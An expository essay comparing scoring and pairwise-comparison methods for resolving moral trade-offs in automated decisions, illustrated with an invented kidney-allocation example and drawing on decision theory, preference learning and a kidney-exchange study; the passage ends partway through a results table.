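# Comparative methods for resolving moral trade-offs in automated decisions

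## Scoring options and comparing them

A moral trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one thing that matters means getting less of another. Computer programs now take part in many such choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security as fields that use large language models (programs trained to produce text) as decision aids. Both these models and older programs that follow fixed rules need some procedure for choosing between options based on their features.

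A scoring method scores each option separately and picks the one with the highest score. A comparative method starts from judgements that one option is better than another and works towards a choice from those, without first giving each option a value. The two methods can look very different in use and still pick the same option every time, depending on whether the comparisons are complete and transitive.

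### One kidney and three patients

Suppose a hospital program must give a single kidney to one of three patients. A criterion is one respect in which options are morally better or worse, and the hospital has chosen three: the years of life the patient would gain from the transplant, the years the patient has already waited, and the number of people who depend on the patient. The figures in this example are invented, and the criteria are not a proposal for how hospitals should allocate organs.

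| Patient | Life-years gained | Years waited | Dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Patient A would gain the most years of life, B has waited longest, and C has the most dependants. No patient matches or beats another on all three criteria, so the program cannot choose by finding one who leads on all of them.

A scoring method gives each patient a number, usually by fixing a rate of exchange between the criteria. If the hospital awards one point for each life-year, half a point for each year waited and one point for each dependant, A scores 15, B 13 and C 11, and A receives the kidney. If a year of waiting earns one and a half points instead, B wins with 19, against 17 for A and 15 for C. If waiting still earns half a point but each dependant earns six, C wins with 26, against 25 for A and 18 for B. The result depends on the weights, and choosing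 them is a moral judgement that somebody has to make. A doctor could instead rate each patient as a whole from 0 to 100, without weights, but would still have to find a number for each patient taken alone.

In a comparative method, a judge, such as a transplant doctor or a member of an ethics committee, looks at two patients at a time and says which of them it would be better to treat. Nobody has to state how many life-years a year of waiting is worth, though the judge may well have such a rate in mind. Comparing every pair takes 45 judgements for ten patients and 4,950 for a hundred, so designers usually collect judgements on some of the pairs and infer the rest.

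### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the standard vocabulary in terms of a single relation, "at least as good as". One option is *better than* another if it is at least as good as the other and the reverse does not hold. Two options are *equally good* if each is at least as good as the other. The logic is the same whether the judgements express a person's wishes or a view about what is impersonally better.

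Comparisons are *complete* if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. How reasonable it is to expect this depends on the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a set of investment portfolios, where completeness is fairly plausible, with a choice between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. It also depends on how comparison is defined. Some economists define preference by what people choose, which makes completeness automatic, since a person who must choose will choose something. The kidney program must choose too, because somebody will receive the organ whatever the judge thinks. Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. The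 program's giving the kidney to A is therefore poor evidence that anyone judged A to be at least as good a choice as B.

Gaps in a ranking have different causes. A doctor who cannot rank A against B may only lack a test result, in which case there is one correct way to fill the gap. In other cases, there are several ways to fill it, and nothing yet determines which the doctor will adopt. Or the gap may be impossible to close, because the doctor finds no basis for weighing four more years of waiting against three more years of life. Some gaps do no harm. If A is better than both B and C, a program with one kidney to give does not need to compare B with C.

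Comparisons are *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A judge with transitive comparisons who puts A above B and B above C must therefore also put A above C. The condition applies to ties too, where it is harder to meet than it looks. In a standard example, each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups calls them equally good. Transitivity would then make the first and last cups equally good, yet the drinker clearly prefers the first. Similarly, suppose each patient on a long list is expected to live a week longer than the last. A doctor who ignored every one-week difference, but not much larger ones, would also violate transitivity.

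A *cycle* is a set of comparisons that runs in a circle. The kidney table yields one if the judge always favours the patient who leads on more criteria: A leads B on life-years and dependants, B leads C on life-years and waiting, and C leads A on waiting and dependants. A *partial order* is a transitive ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. A judge who finds A and B each better than C, and cannot rank A against B, has produced a partial order. (Mathematicians often reserve that term for rankings without ties and call the version that allows ties a preorder.)

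A ranking can contain ordinal or cardinal information. *Ordinal* information gives only the order of the options, for example that A is better than B and B better than C. *Cardinal* information also includes the size of the differences, for example that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. A program using a ranking can look for an optimal option or a maximal one. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no available option is better. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), Sen argues that people often overlook this difference and treat reasoning as unfinished until it finds an optimal option. For the judge who puts A and B above C but leaves A and B unranked against each other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. The judge still has good reason to rule out C. If A and B had been equally good, both would have been optimal. The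 cycle has no optimal or maximal option, because for each patient there is another who is better.

### Incommensurable values and comparable options

People who distrust scoring often object that life-years, waiting time and dependants are "incommensurable". Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) remarks that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays separates two that matter for the choice between scoring and comparing. Things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them precisely, and incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them.

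The usage of "incommensurable" is still unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, as revised by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), applies the word to any two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. An earlier edition used "incommensurable" only for abstract values and "incomparable" for the concrete things that have them. The earlier usage suits the kidney case better because it separates statements about criteria from statements about patients. There may be no unit that measures both a year of life and a year of waiting, and one patient may still have the better claim to the kidney.

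Incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of measurement, does not entail incomparability. Chang argues that one option can be morally better than another without being better by a precise amount, such as 2.34 units. Sen makes the same point with fruit: someone who loves bananas and hates apples will take the banana without needing a unit that measures both. In Chang's collection, John Finnis, David Wiggins and Michael Stocker argue that without a common unit we must abandon the instruction to pursue the greatest amount of value. Chang answers that theories that give this instruction seem able to do without precise units, but still need comparability, since nobody can trade costs against benefits that cannot be compared at all. Chang's answer looks right for choosing one patient out of three, because picking the best requires only a ranking. The objection is stronger against the weighted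 sums above, because they assume a rate of exchange between the criteria, and if no correct rate exists, the hospital has invented the one it uses.

Comparing two options also requires a value to compare them by, which Chang calls the *covering value*. The claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, a children's game, is incomplete because philosophy may be better for gaining understanding but worse for relaxation or hand-eye coordination. In the kidney case, the order is A, B, C by life-years, B, C, A by waiting, and C, A, B by dependants. The hospital still needs a ranking by who ought to have the kidney. That covering value includes the three criteria, and the judge has to combine them.

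The covering value also limits what can justify a choice. Chang imagines a judge who awards a piano prize for musical talent and defends the decision by saying that the winner played the judge's favourite Chopin. The losing pianist can fairly reply that this has nothing to do with talent. Changing the wording of a question can also change the covering value. "Which patient would benefit more?" and "Which patient has the stronger claim?" involve different covering values, so a program that pools the answers mixes two rankings. Options cannot be compared if the covering value does not apply to them, as when someone asks whether the number four is tastier than the colour blue. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable and mostly leave them aside.

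A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, draws a practical lesson from Chang for training language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, usually through a reward model, a second program that predicts those judgements as a number. The post opposes using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmfulness and trading off their scores. It recommends instead asking people which of two answers is better with respect to a single consideration, such as benefit to humanity. The post offers no experiment and concedes that separate reward models currently perform well. A commenter doubted that any major developer combines separate scores and added that nobody yet has access to the standard of what benefits humanity.

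The proposal replaces the formula for weighing help against harm with the judgment of the people who compare the answers. The single reward model still gives each answer a score, so a program can produce a number for every option from comparisons alone.

### When numbers can stand for comparisons

By a basic theorem of decision theory, numbers can represent the relation "at least as good as" on a finite set of options if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Numbers represent the relation when one option has at least as high a number as another exactly when it is at least as good. The better option then always has the higher number, and equally good options have the same number.

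*Theory of Choice*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses counting to prove the harder half of the result, that numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. Each option's number is how many options it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is better than Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as. X's count also includes X, which Y's does not, so X has the higher number. If X and Y are equally good, their counts are the same. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases. The easier half is that any relation represented by numbers must be complete and transitive, because one of any two numbers is at least as high as the other, and "at least as high as" is transitive.

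Applied to three judges of the kidney case, the counting rule gives the following numbers.

| The judge's comparisons | A | B | C | Do the numbers represent them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A over C, B over C, A and B unranked | 2 | 2 | 1 | No: A and B appear equally good |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 2 | 2 | 2 | No: all three appear equally good |

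Changing the counting rule would not fix the last two failures, because no other numbers would do better. For the cycle, A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. For the partial order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 preserve the judge's ranking of A and B above C, but they also put A above B, which the judge never did. Giving A and B equal numbers would add a tie that the judge did not assert either.

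The numbers are also far from unique. Any change that preserves their order produces an equally good representation. Lecture slides from Columbia University show this with three snacks in a fixed order of preference: the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the order, and so do 100,000, −1 and −2, or 1, 0.9999 and 0.998. The gaps between such numbers therefore carry no information. Nor does a high number show that an option is good in any absolute sense, since the count behind it records only how the option stands to the others. (Some infinite sets of options need a further condition, continuity, but a waiting list is finite.)

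Wasson and colleagues build a test for language models on this theorem. They ask models which of two moral violations is worse and check whether the choices fit a ranking. A model whose choices are circular cannot have consistently picked the violation that ranks higher on a single scale of wrongness. They acknowledge that passing the test proves less, because a process with no moral content could also produce orderly choices.

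If a judge's comparisons are complete and transitive, the two kinds of method differ only in their inputs. A program that stores the first judge's comparisons and one that stores the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will both give the kidney to A, or to B if A withdraws. A hospital's weights may rank the patients differently from a doctor's comparisons, but that is a disagreement about the patients, and another set of numbers would match the doctor's order exactly.

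The results also differ when completeness or transitivity fails. A scoring program still assigns every patient a number, so it treats A and B as ranked or tied even if the judge did not. A comparative program can record the gap or the cycle, but its designers must then decide what it should do next, because the comparisons alone no longer determine which patient to choose. Which behaviour is preferable depends on the source of the irregularity. If a tired doctor contradicted himself late in a long session, a score that removes the contradiction may be an improvement. If neither patient is better and they are not equally good either, the score has introduced a ranking or a tie that does not exist. Chang holds that such options can still be comparable, and she calls this relation parity.

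## What a ranking gives a machine and what it leaves out

### How the choice of scale changes a score

A program that allocates kidneys by adding up life-years, waiting time and dependants must first put them on a common scale. It can do this in several ordinary ways, and the choice between them can decide who gets a kidney. Comparative methods don't need a common scale, which is one of the main arguments for them.

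Suppose the hospital gives the three criteria weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program could set the worst value on each criterion to 0 and the best to 1. For life-years, A then scores 1, C scores 0, and B scores 0.5, because 9 is halfway between 6 and 12. Or the program could divide each value by the largest on that criterion, so that A scores 1, B scores 0.75 and C scores 0.5.

| Patient | Scaled from worst to best | Total | Divided by the largest value | Total |
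|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.333 + 0.2 × 0.667 | 0.733 |
| B | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.333 | 0.742 |
| C | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 1 | 0.650 |

A wins on one scale and B on the other, although the patients and the weights are the same. The reason is that the two scales imply different rates of exchange. On the worst-to-best scale, a difference of six life-years counts for 0.5 and a difference of four years' waiting counts for 0.3, so a year of waiting is worth 0.9 life-years. If the program divides by the largest value, it takes twelve life-years to make up 0.5 and six years' waiting to make up 0.3, and a year of waiting is worth 1.2 life-years. B has waited four years longer than A, so the change helps B. (A dependant also becomes worth more,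 which helps A, but by less.)

The worst-to-best scale also depends on who else is on the list. Suppose a fourth patient, D, would gain one life-year, has waited three years and has two dependants. D comes last by a wide margin, but adding D changes the range of life-years from 6–12 to 1–12. This raises B's total to 0.66 while A's stays at 0.60, so B gets the kidney. A judge who compares A with B directly doesn't have to choose a scale and has no reason to consider D.

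Defenders of scoring can fairly reply that the hospital stated its weights without saying what they were weights of. If a committee instead decides that going from 6 to 12 life-years counts for 0.5, going from 2 to 6 years' waiting for 0.3, and going from 1 to 3 dependants for 0.2, it has fixed how much of one factor makes up for a loss in another. A program that divides by the largest value must then convert the weights to 1, 0.45 and 0.3. The totals become 1.35 for A, 1.30 for B and 1.10 for C, and A leads B by 0.05, exactly as on the other scale. Adding D now gives D a negative life-year score without changing anyone else's.

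*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) describes a rule with the same structure, for adding up gains and losses to different people whose levels of well-being cannot be compared. The rule picks one fixed difference in well-being for each person, measures that person's gain or loss as a multiple of it, and adds the multiples. In the hospital's case, criteria take the place of people, and the committee's six life-years and four years of waiting are the fixed differences. The total is the same whether the hospital counts in years or in months. So the argument from conventions counts against bare weights, but not against scoring in general.

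### Choosing without a perfect option

Choosing also requires less information than scoring. To pick the best of three patients, the program does not need to know how good a perfect allocation would be or how far each patient falls short of it. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen makes a similar argument against what he calls transcendental theories, which describe a perfectly just society. He argues that people choosing between policies neither need such a description nor learn enough from it. Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. In the kidney case, the ideal is an imaginary patient who would gain twelve years, has waited six and has three dependants. A, B and C each fall short of that patient on two criteria, but the ideal does not determine which shortfall is worst.

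A reviewer for La Vie des idées, a French online magazine, objects to the mountain analogy because everyone already knows to compare mountains by height, whereas people must first settle whether the standard for justice is liberty, collective happiness or something else. The objection is correct, and it matches Chang's point that every comparison needs a covering value. But a standard is different from a perfect option, so the hospital can decide how the three criteria bear on who ought to have the kidney without describing an ideal patient.

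In *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?*, Robeyns (2010) agrees with Sen that an ideal is not enough for choosing well and that political philosophers give ideals too much attention, but she argues that we sometimes need one. Suppose a society stands at 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect justice. One reform would raise it to 70 and another to 55, so a comparison favours the first. But after the first reform the society could never get past 80, while after the second it could eventually reach 95. Robeyns concludes that we need a "navigation map" with the ideal marked on it.

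Her example shows that comparing only the next steps can go wrong. It is less clear that the example requires an ideal, because the reasoning never uses the perfect score of 100. It is enough to compare 80 with 95 and have some view about how long the society would spend at 55. An ideal might still help people who cannot foresee where each path leads. Likewise, if A in the kidney program will soon be too ill for surgery and B can safely wait for the next organ, the program should compare sequences of transplants and not just today's three patients.

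Robeyns also argues that ideals help to expose less obvious injustices. In a country where most citizens believe that women and men already have full equality, anyone who wants to check that belief needs principles that define full equality. A ranking can put one arrangement above another, but it gives no grounds for calling any of them fully just, or even good enough. This matters for a machine because the best of three options may still be unacceptable, for example if all three transplants are very likely to fail. Designers can add a benchmark to the list, such as offering the organ to another hospital, and reject any patient who does not rank above it. The program then has a minimum standard, though its inputs are still comparisons.

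Nebel shows that ethical rules can compare outcomes using only the order of people's levels of well-being. He replaces the numbers in theories of well-being with what they are supposed to represent, which is how good an outcome is for each person. In the simplest version of his framework, these levels have an order and nothing more. One of his rules picks a level and prefers the outcome in which more people are above it. If the counts are equal, the rule prefers the outcome whose worst-off person is better off, and if that is also equal, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. Suppose that treating A would leave A in good health, B very ill and C ill, while treating B would leave A ill, B in fair health and C ill. If the chosen level is "ill", one person is above it in each outcome. The worst-off person is very ill in the first outcome and only ill in the second, so the rule favours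 treating B, and it doesn't need a measure of how much better good health is than fair health.

One might suspect that singling out a level brings in more than ordinal information. Nebel answers with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by hardness without measuring the gaps between them. A collector can insist on rocks above a certain Mohs level, and the scale is still only an order. The point has consequences for an older theorem by d'Aspremont and Gevers. They showed that ordinal comparisons between people, under some plausible conditions, force a choice between absolute priority for the worst-off person affected and absolute priority for the best-off. One condition is that the verdict must not change if everyone's number is transformed in the same order-preserving way. For numbers this looks harmless, like a change of units. Nebel replies that, if we apply the condition to well-being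 itself, it covers real changes in people's lives, and we may reject it. (He answers Arrow's theorem about combining rankings in a similar way.)

Nebel assumes, however, that there are degrees to which an outcome is good for someone, and he sets aside the view that there are only better and worse things. His argument therefore supports methods that need only an order, but it does not show that comparisons are more basic than the values they compare.

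### Asking people to compare or to rate

Supporters of comparative methods also claim that people are better at comparing two things than at rating each one. Ratings have to mean the same thing each time, but one doctor's 70 may be another's 50, and a doctor may mark more generously in the morning than in the afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) lists such shifting and inflated marks as a drawback of numerical scores. A doctor who gives every patient high marks can still rank the right patient first.

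Ratings contain everything that comparisons do if people compare things by rating each of them first, since the higher rating then shows which one they would choose. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) tested that assumption in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each one a number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The other two, which involved advertising taglines and the relevance of search results, had none, so their error is how often the workers disagreed with one another.

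| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time comparing | Median time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
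| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared items made fewer errors on six of the seven tasks and finished all seven faster. Accuracy improved a lot on the tasks with circles and piano notes, but only slightly on spelling.

The researchers also tested small groups on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each version, combining their answers with a statistical model, and comparing the result with the truth. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, to measure how well the estimated order matched the true one. Comparing did better than rating on all three tasks, with 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes, and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling. It also gave closer estimates of the actual distances and pitches, but rating was very slightly better at estimating the number of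 spelling mistakes. This fits the paper's mathematical result that, if its models are right, both methods improve at the same rate as answers accumulate, and comparing is more accurate only if its answers are sufficiently less noisy.

None of these tasks was a moral one. The two without correct answers are perhaps the closest, and the differences there were small and in opposite directions. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analysed six experiments of this type, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from ratings. It found stronger evidence that comparing and rating produce different answers in the tasks it treats as more subjective, which were photo ages, search results and taglines. This does not show which answers are better, but it suggests that a hospital could get a different ranking from the same doctors by asking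 them to compare patients instead of rating them. Comparing is probably quicker for moral questions too, but we do not know whether it is more accurate, and people's answers to forced comparisons can be unstable.

### Risk and the size of differences

A ranking is most limited when the program cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. Suppose a judge ranks patients A, B and C in that order, and the program can either give the kidney to B now or wait for a laboratory test on A. The test has an even chance of clearing A for surgery. If the test does not clear A, the kidney will be suitable only for C. The program must therefore choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst.

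If treating patients A, B and C is worth 1, 0.9 and 0, then waiting, with an even chance of treating A or C, is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so treating B is better. If treating B is worth only 0.1, waiting is better. The order is A, B, C in both cases, so a program given only the order cannot tell whether to wait. Asking a thousand more doctors to rank the patients would not help if they all gave the same order. If they disagreed, the share who chose B over C would not directly measure how much better B is, because that share also depends on how noisy the judgements are.

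A ranking settles some choices between gambles. If treating A ranks above treating C, a 70% chance of treating A and a 30% chance of treating C is better than a 50% chance of each, however much better treating A is. The ranking alone can't settle the choice when one option has a higher chance of the best outcome and the other has a lower chance of the worst.

Comparisons can also supply the missing sizes, provided that the judge compares gambles as well as patients. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern began with preferences between lotteries and worked back to the values of the outcomes. History of Economic Thought, a reference website, describes this approach as the great insight behind their theory of expected utility.

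For the kidney program, we can work out a numerical value for treating B by asking the judge only for comparisons. We set the value of treating A at 1 and of treating C at 0, then ask whether treating B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. If it is, B's value is above 0.5, and we next ask about a 75% chance of A with C otherwise. Each answer halves the range in which B's value can lie, so seven answers narrow it to less than 0.01. If the judge finds B exactly as good as a 90% chance of A with C otherwise, B's value is 0.9.

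The method works only if the judge's comparisons satisfy certain axioms, which Abram Demski summarises for the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research. Completeness and transitivity must now hold for gambles as well as for outcomes. The other two axioms are new:

- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it stays so when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

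Continuity guarantees that B has a value, and independence lets the program use that value in other gambles. For example, the judge finds B as good as a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, so by independence we can substitute that gamble for B in an even chance of treating B or C. The result is a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of C. Its value is 0.45, which is also the average of B's value and C's (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0). Any gamble over the three patients reduces in this way to some chance of A against C, and a higher chance of A is better. *Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, uses a longer list of axioms that states some of these steps separately, including the rule for multiplying out a gamble within a gamble.

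Once someone has chosen the zero and the unit, these axioms fix all the other values. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves that these values exist and are unique, and a computer has checked the proof line by line. We can therefore meaningfully say that the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B, which we could not do with only the order.

But values measured with gambles describe what the judge would do under risk, which may not match how much better the judge thinks one outcome is than another. A judge might demand a 90% chance of treating A because B is nearly as good a choice, or because the judge dislikes taking chances with patients, and the answers don't show which reason applies. Nebel describes a method without gambles, in which the judge says whether A's advantage over B is greater than B's advantage over C. If the two are equal, B's value is 0.5. This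 method needs its own axioms, for example that differences add up and that any difference can be split into equal halves. If the same judge puts B at 0.5 by this method and at 0.9 by the gambles, the hospital must decide whether the judge's caution should guide the program.

The axioms are also open to dispute as rules for moral judgement. Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. A hospital may reject any risk that the program will transplant an organ without consent, however small the risk and however much a patient would gain. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) want an AI system to treat a human's instruction to shut down in this way, giving it absolute priority over its task. They replace the single number with a list of numbers that the system compares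 in order, so that a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie.

People often violate independence. A judge may prefer treating B for certain to an 80% chance of treating A, yet prefer a 20% chance of treating A to a 25% chance of treating B, with C treated otherwise in every case. Moving three-quarters of A's or B's chance to C turns the first pair of options into the second, so independence requires the judge to prefer B's option in both. This is a version of the Allais paradox, which EconPort (2006), an economics teaching website, gives as an example of how people routinely break the axioms in experiments. Some violations may be mistakes, but others look reasonable. If A and B have equally strong claims, a judge may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the kidney to A. Independence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving the kidney to either of them outright.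 Counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome could restore the axiom, but the judge would then have to rank more than three outcomes.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rationality does not require anyone to satisfy the axioms of expected utility. They add that the theory does not specify which preferences are morally acceptable, so a judge with indefensible views about who deserves a kidney could satisfy every axiom. They also doubt that people's preferences are complete, and mention ranges of values as one way to represent the gaps. Suppose the judge prefers treating B to any gamble with less than a 60% chance of A, prefers the gamble once the chance is above 95%, and cannot rank the cases in between. B's value then lies between 0.6 and 0.95. The program can still choose to treat B instead of waiting for a test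 that A has only a 50% chance of passing.

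## Learning a ranking from pairwise moral judgements

New patients join a waiting list all the time, so a program that relies on comparisons needs a way to rank patients whom nobody has compared. Designers usually describe each option by its features, ask people to choose between some of the pairs, and use statistics to find the scoring rule that best explains those choices. They then use that rule to rank new options.

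### From choices to scores

The features are the facts about an option that the program takes into account. In the kidney example, patient A is represented by the list (12, 2, 2), which gives life-years gained, years waited and number of dependants. B is (9, 6, 1) and C is (6, 4, 3). Suppose each doctor on a panel picks one patient from each pair. The doctors will not always agree, and the same doctor may choose differently on another day, so the hospital gets the percentage of choices that favoured each patient in a pair rather than a clear ranking.

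A *random utility model* explains such percentages by giving each option a hidden score. Whenever a judge compares two options, random noise raises or lowers each score, and the judge picks the option with the higher total. Noise often reverses the order of two options with similar scores but rarely does so when the scores are far apart.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the first model of this kind in 1927. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, use a version of it for choices about driverless-car accidents. An option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the noise follows a bell curve. The probability that a judge picks option x over option y is then

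P(x over y) = Φ(β·(x − y))

Here x and y list the features of the two options, and β is a list of weights, one for each feature. To calculate β·(x − y), we subtract y's value from x's on each feature, multiply the difference by that feature's weight, and add up the results. Φ turns the total into a probability, the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below it. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

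The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes noise of a slightly different shape and has a simpler formula. If s_x and s_y are the scores of the two options,

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_x − s_y)))

The scores can again be weighted sums of features, or each option can have a separate score of its own.

To fit either model, a computer looks for the weights or scores that would make the judges' actual answers most probable. The *likelihood* is the probability of all the answers together. If the noise in each answer is independent, it is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each choice. Its logarithm is easier to maximise because it is a sum:

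log-likelihood = Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

A choice that the model gave an 80% probability adds −0.22 to the sum, and one that it gave 20% adds −1.61, so confident mistakes lower the sum the most. When the scores are weighted sums, this function has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and a computer can maximise it efficiently.

Suppose the doctors choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing x over y are exp(s_x − s_y), where s_x and s_y are the options' scores, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds of A over B are 80 to 20, or 4, and the odds of B over C are 70 to 30, or about 2.33. The odds of A over C are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, which is a probability of 90.3%. If we set C's score at 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is 2.23. Thurstone's model predicts 91.4%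 from the same answers, so the choice of model makes little difference here.

To rank a patient whom the doctors have never seen, the program needs a weight for each feature. Weights of 0.5 for a life-year, 0.15 for a year of waiting and 0.48 for a dependant fit the example, because they put A 1.38 ahead of B and B 0.84 ahead of C, which gives the observed 80% and 70%. If patient E joins the list with 8 life-years to gain, 12 years of waiting and one dependant, E scores 6.28, between A's 7.26 and B's 5.88. The program ranks E second and predicts that the doctors would choose E over B 60% of the time.

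But weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.18 fit the doctors' answers exactly as well. With these weights, waiting time doesn't count and B ranks above E, again with a probability of 60%. Two percentages are not enough to determine three weights, so the hospital would have to ask about more pairs, especially patients who differ a lot in waiting time.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how many comparisons their model needs from each voter. They simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features, generated choices from those weights, and fitted the model to the choices. They checked how often the fitted models and the true weights gave the same collective winner among five options. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100. Real people may need to make more comparisons, because the simulated voters followed the model exactly.

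A weighted sum can also fail to represent people's judgements. Suppose three patients differ only in age, and every judge would treat a 20-year-old before a 10-year-old and either of them before a 70-year-old. If the model has a single weight for age, the comparisons with the 70-year-old, where the gaps are 50 and 60 years, outweigh the comparison with a gap of 10, and the fitted weight favours youth at every age. The program then ranks the 10-year-old above the 20-year-old, contradicting every judge. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that linear models can contradict a unanimous judgement under a broad family of fitting rules, including Bradley–Terry's, and report that later work extends the result to richer models. Designers can add a separate effect for childhood if they notice the problem.

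### The assumption of a single order

Both models assume that judges' choices reflect one underlying order. The fitted scores are numbers, so they cannot represent a cycle, whatever the answers were. Suppose the doctors choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the hospital asks about each pair equally often. The best fit is three equal scores, which predict 50% for every pair. The patients appear tied, although the doctors had a clear majority on each question. To discover this, someone has to compare the model's predictions with the original answers, because the scores show no trace of it. (As Halpern and colleagues point out, a group can produce such a cycle even if every member's own ranking is transitive.)

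The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than transitivity. If the doctors chose A over C only 75% of the time, the majority order would still be A, B, C, but no Bradley–Terry scores would match the percentages for all three pairs. The model also cannot distinguish doctors who find two patients equally good from doctors who cannot rank them and pick one at random, because both groups choose each patient 50% of the time.

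### The kidney exchange study

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied the method from the first survey question to a working algorithm. In a kidney exchange, unlike in a hospital with one kidney to give, each patient brings a willing but medically incompatible donor, and a program looks for swaps among these pairs. Committees often set the weights these programs use, but the researchers wanted to derive weights from people's judgements. They ran their surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2016 and 2017.

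The researchers first asked 100 participants to name four attributes of a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team discarded attributes that the existing US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. Age came first, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Next came aspects of health that people see as controllable, such as diet and drug use (53 and 5), and aspects they see as involuntary, such as a cancer prognosis (44 and 9). Dependants came fourth (18 and 5), and the study kept only the top three. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

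They then reduced each attribute to two values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. This gave eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. A new group of 289 participants imagined giving a single kidney to one of two patients and judged all 28 pairs in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. Half the participants saw each pair in the opposite order on the screen, to cancel out any effect of position. The survey took seven minutes on average, which is at most 15 seconds per choice.

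The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each profile has a positive weight p, and

P(x over y) = p_x / (p_x + p_y)

This is the same model as before, with p equal to exp(s). Only the ratios between weights matter, so the researchers set the highest to 1.

| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
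| 30 | Rare | Cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
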